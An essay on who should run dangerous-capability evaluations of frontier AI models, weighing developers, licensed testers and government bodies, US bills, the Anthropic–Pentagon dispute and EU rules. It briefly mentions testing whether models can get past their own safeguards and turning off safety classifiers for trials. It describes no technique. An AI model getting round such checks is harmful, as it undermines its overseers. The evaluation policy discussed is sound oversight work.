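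For the biological test, Thurnherr and colleagues want governments to pay several outside groups, and perhaps require companies to write tests that others can check. That seems right, but they assume such a study would be fairly cheap and need no special access to the model. A government that wants to repeat the Massachusetts laboratory trial will need a large budget, and someone will have to persuade the companies to turn off their safety classifiers.

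The method works least well for CSAM. Its criterion for sensitive information relies on clearance, but clearance doesn't make it legal to handle illegal images. In the United States, only the police pass the first step. In Britain, other testers could pass it once ministers approve them under the new testing defence. Legal permission therefore needs to be a separate criterion, checked first, because a country could otherwise give the job to the best experts even though doing it would be a crime.

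The paper's 15 authors include people from Apollo Research, SecureBio and UK AISI, all of which could receive some of the work it recommends. But the general idea also has support from *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which compared nine systems for checking companies in other industries. Public bodies, or private inspectors they appointed, tended to do more of the work when the risk was high and the information sensitive. However, too much government involvement could make the checks less efficient.

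### Can developers judge their own products?

There is a good case for developers to test their own models first, because they know them best and can start months before an outsider gets a copy. But these advantages don't explain why a developer should have the final say. Finding a danger can delay a release, which gives developers a reason to go easy on their own models.

Outside testers have a milder version of the same problem if they depend on developers for their next contract, and licensing them doesn't remove it. Suppose three licensed testers catch 50%, 70% and 90% of dangerous models. Half of the dangerous models will pass if every developer hires the most lenient tester, compared with 30% if a public body assigns testers at random.

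Thurnherr and colleagues suggest something similar, in which a public body would negotiate with the developer on behalf of an outside tester, including over access to the model. This would make the tester less afraid of losing a customer. Officials would also see what the contract covers, so they could tell if a company had paid for a biology test that left out the most worrying questions.

### Can governments judge capabilities that they want?

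The paper treats government institutes as independent, but by this it mainly means that they are independent of AI companies. Governments have interests of their own. For example, NSA decides which models count as covered under the June executive order, and it also spies on foreign networks. A model that can break into a well-defended network would be a danger to NSA if criminals had it, but NSA could also benefit from using it itself.

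That conflict is more likely to affect what officials do after a test than what they report from it. They might not tell the developer about a software flaw that the model found, or might press the company for a version without safeguards. NSA probably wouldn't call a dangerous model safe, because an agency that wants a capability for itself has strong reasons to measure it accurately and keep it away from others.

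A government can reduce the conflict by giving the final judgment to a body that doesn't use the capability. CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, is closer to that than NSA because it belongs to the Commerce Department, though it still relies on other agencies' experts. A second institute in an allied country would also help, because one government would find it harder to hide an awkward result. The conflict may be smaller for nuclear weapons, because the US weapons laboratories already know how to design a bomb and have less to gain from a chatbot that can design one.

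### Do officials have enough people and computers?

The American center has a budget of $10 million a year. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, the whole budget would pay for only 40 specialists, with nothing left for computers.

A shortage of computing power can also make a model look safer than it is, since models get better at long cyberattacks when testers give them more computing power. The developer could lend officials the computing power, but it would then decide how thoroughly they could test its model.

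Congress has considered spending more. A House discussion draft from June 2026 would have authorised $100 million a year for the center from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Even if the authorisation became law, Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. The draft's sponsors split it into smaller bills, and by mid-September none had reached the House floor.

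Thurnherr and colleagues think public bodies can build expertise if they have enough money, but worry that a government institute could become a "single point of failure" when budgets fall. That risk is a good reason to pay several outside groups to run the biological and cyber tests. Paying outside groups helps much less with nuclear weapons, because a group without clearance can't check the answers, however much funding it has.

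### What happened between Anthropic and the Defense Department?

A voluntary arrangement can also end because the two sides disagree about something else. Anthropic's contract terms banned the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, insisted on being able to use the model for any lawful purpose, and the negotiations failed.

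When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The designation required military contractors to cut commercial ties with the company. Anthropic challenged it in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

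In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. She found that the department had retaliated against the company for publicly criticising it, and had blacklisted the company without giving it a chance to respond. The department's risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology, which she thought Anthropic could easily have corrected.

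The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law. On 25 September, it ruled by two votes to one that the department could exclude Anthropic from its supply chain. The judges did not doubt the company's motives, but held that this law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, before the court had decided, Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

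No public evidence shows that the dispute stopped any safety test. CAISI still counted Anthropic among its partners in May, and UK AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. NNSA's case is uncertain. It was reviewing its use of Anthropic's technology in early March, but Lin's order blocked the wider government ban about three weeks later, and the block was still in place in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The September ruling covers only the Defense Department's work, so NNSA, which is part of the Energy Department, was apparently free to test Claude for most of the year. It hasn't said whether it did, and its officials could have lost interest without being ordered to stop.

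The government told the appeals court that Claude might be unreliable, citing the model's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). But other parts of the government had spent two years helping Anthropic decide what Claude shouldn't answer. A developer that wants military contracts may now think harder before accepting such help.

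### Would compulsory testing work better?

A law could oblige developers to submit models and agencies to test them, whatever their leaders thought of each other, but it could also give a hostile administration more power over a company. A secret test could contain a mistake like the misunderstanding Lin describes, so a compulsory scheme should at least let the developer, or a cleared lawyer acting for it, see enough of the evidence to respond to it.

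Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the strictest version in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for not complying. The department has the experts needed for nuclear questions and many of those needed for biology, but it has much less experience of deciding whether a commercial product should go on sale.

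The bill hasn't become law. In mid-September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the two senators were pressing for a vote on AI legislation. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators would even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

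The main House bill would use licensed private testers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, included its ideas in their June draft and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, gives the most detailed public account of the bill's requirements and raises concerns about their cost. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and pay for a yearly audit of whether they followed it. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan was good enough.

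The verifier's job is harder than the auditor's and requires much of the knowledge that private bodies lack. For example, a verifier judging a company's plan to stop its model from helping with nuclear weapons may have to trust the company's account of what the National Nuclear Security Administration told it, unless the Energy Department agrees to help.

The Commerce Department would license the verifiers and could revoke their licences if their work failed in practice. Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, argues that this lets verifiers compete to improve their methods. Verifiers might also compete to be lenient, since developers hire them. The bill tries to limit this with conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly government study of the market. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities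 And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

Josh Gottheimer, another House Democrat, thinks private audits are not enough and wants compulsory government review of the most advanced models. A third House bill, the ATOMIC Act, covers only nuclear risks. It would have the Energy Department's laboratories test whether models can produce sensitive nuclear information or get past their own safeguards, according to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*. Developers would have to provide secure access and technical information. The department would report to Congress within a year, and the programme would last seven years.

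The ATOMIC Act fits the criteria best because it gives nuclear testing to the people who already have the secrets. Congress could combine it with the FRONTIER Act and let private verifiers rely on the laboratories' nuclear findings. But a plan to hack a reactor is both a cyber and a nuclear problem, and with the work divided this way, each tester might leave it to the other. Someone would need to test for such combined threats, and CAISSI would be a sensible choice. None of the three House proposals is aimed at CSAM, so testing for it would still need its own legal permission.

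None of these American bills had become law by early December. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November. Instead, Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has said he hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk. Trump still prefers "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and he could veto a bill that goes much further.

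### The European rules

The European Union already requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that present systemic risks. When the law was new, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) warned that no standards existed to ensure the quality of these evaluations. It called for tests that measure what they are meant to, predict behaviour outside the test, and give the same results when other people repeat them. The last requirement will be hard to meet with secret tests, because few people can repeat them.

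Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to running their own tests. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer looked early for suitable evaluators and couldn't find any.

The second exception could matter a lot for secret subjects. A developer might advertise for someone to test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, get no qualified applicants because the qualified people work for governments, and release the model after running only its own tests. The Code can't increase the number of experts who are free to talk, but it covers CBRN and cyber risks by name, so a signatory can't leave them out.

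Signing the Code is a voluntary way for a company to show that it complies with a binding law, and a company that doesn't sign has to show it some other way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The European Commission has been able to enforce the law's requirements for these models since August 2026. Europe is therefore ahead of the United States in requiring tests, although most of the secret knowledge and most of the leading developers are American.

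### Who gets left out?

Small developers would escape most of the American requirements. The FRONTIER Act would require a licensed verifier only for companies that had revenue above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The ATOMIC Act would apply to companies that had invested at least $2 billion over five years. These limits spare start-ups a heavy expense, but a company's finances are a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A company that spends $1.9 billion well could build a model with more knowledge of weapons than the leading models had a year earlier.

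Small companies may also want tests they can't get. A small company that asks NNSA to check its model has less to offer than Anthropic or OpenAI, and officials with limited staff will sensibly test the most capable models first. A compulsory scheme for large developers could make small ones wait even longer. Governments could reserve some testing time for them, or publish a reduced version of each test that a small company could run itself.

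Developers of open-weight models need more thorough tests. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that testers have to be able to retrain such a model, because its users can. They suggest that testers also retrain some closed models, in case somebody steals the weights. Open-weight models are the easiest for outsiders to study because anybody can test them after release, but by then the developer can't take them back.

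Foreign developers are harder to include. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a developer covers any entity in "interstate or foreign commerce", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), so it doesn't exempt a Chinese or French company that sells to Americans. But an American official can't easily punish a company with no staff or assets in the country, and is unlikely to give it a detailed report on its model's nuclear knowledge. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes in countries with leading developers could run the most critical tests on behalf of other countries' institutes. The other countries would get a result, but would have to trust a secret test run by a foreign government.

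Businesses that use AI models, such as hospitals and banks, may also need to test a model as part of their own systems, but *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that developers rarely give them the information this requires.

Independent researchers often can't get permission to test a model. AI companies' terms of service tend to forbid attempts to produce harmful answers, so a researcher looking for a weakness may lose her account or be threatened with legal action. In March 2024, a group led by Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a safe harbour. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who tested in good faith and reported their findings responsibly. They would also promise not to close those researchers' accounts, and would let an independent body such as a university help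 decide who qualified, so that a company couldn't admit only researchers it favoured.

Europe has adopted part of the idea. Signatories to the Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators they give access to, either by taking legal action or by cutting off their access, if the evaluators follow rules such as not disrupting the service and not using their findings to threaten anyone. This protection is narrower than the 2024 proposal because it mainly helps evaluators the company has already accepted.

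The United States has not gone as far. A House bill from Deborah Ross, a Democrat, would make it easier to report flaws in AI systems voluntarily and to track them. That would give a researcher somewhere to send her findings, but it wouldn't protect her account while she looked for flaws. And no company's promise can protect her from prosecution if the model produces a real weapon design or an image of child abuse.
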